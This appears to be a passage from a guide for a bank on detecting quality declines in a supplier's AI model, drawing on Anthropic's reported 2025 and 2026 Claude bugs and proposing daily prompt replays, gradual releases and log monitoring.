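The change of 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude remembered less and less of its reasoning. The code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. This is a reason for the bank to test conversations that a customer leaves and resumes after an hour.

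The length limit was one addition to the system prompt, and Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With many evaluations, a drop in one is likely to occur by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show a similar drop. The original tests were too narrow, though this does not prove that Anthropic had overfitted the prompt to them.

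Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality. The bank could release changes gradually too, by giving a new version to 5% of its customers first, as long as it can return them to the old one quickly.

### When the supplier changes the model

If the supplier announces a new model, the bank should treat it as a significant change and test both models while the old one is still available. The system prompt may also need changes. Anthropic says each of its models behaves slightly differently, and that it adjusts Claude Code before each release.

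An unannounced change is harder to find, because the bank has no record of what happens on the supplier's servers. But it can save the exact prompts its assistant sent, including the retrieved passages, and send them to the model again every day. If the answers to these prompts get worse, the cause is probably the model or the supplier's servers. If they stay the same while the complete assistant gets worse, the bank should check its documents, retriever and filters.

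The bank should spread these requests over the day and over several sessions, because in the 2025 routing bug a user whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the chance that at least one of 200 independent requests will encounter it is about 80%, and an affected request may still return a correct answer. A small daily test will therefore detect a large decline much sooner than a slight one.

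Daily tests will also produce some false alarms, so the bank could confirm any alarm with a larger test before it acts.

To save money, the bank can drop questions whose results hardly ever change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness, and the result never changed for 5,604 of them. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two cheaper versions of the model scored differently from the original. The bank should still keep any question where a wrong answer would be dangerous, even if the assistant has always passed it.

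A second route to the same model can help locate the fault. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service, compared with 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. If the saved prompts work through one route and fail through another, the model is probably sound, and the bank can switch to the route that works.

Ordinary logs can also reveal a change. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files from Claude Code and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. The bank could track how often its assistant refuses a question, consults a document or passes a customer to a member of staff.

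The supplier's notices can confirm a suspicion, but they may come late. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that it had identified the causes of the decline. This was more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. Until the supplier finds the cause, the bank can return to an earlier model, use another that it has already tested, or pass the affected questions to its staff. It should also send the supplier examples that reproduce the failure. Anthropic says such reports helped it find the faults of 2026.

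The supplier's repair is another reason to test again. After the 2025 repair, Anthropic said that a few users might benefit from readjusting top-p, a setting that excludes improbable words. The bank may also have added workarounds. If it had set its output filter to delete stray Thai characters, that rule would now damage correct answers to customers who write in Thai.
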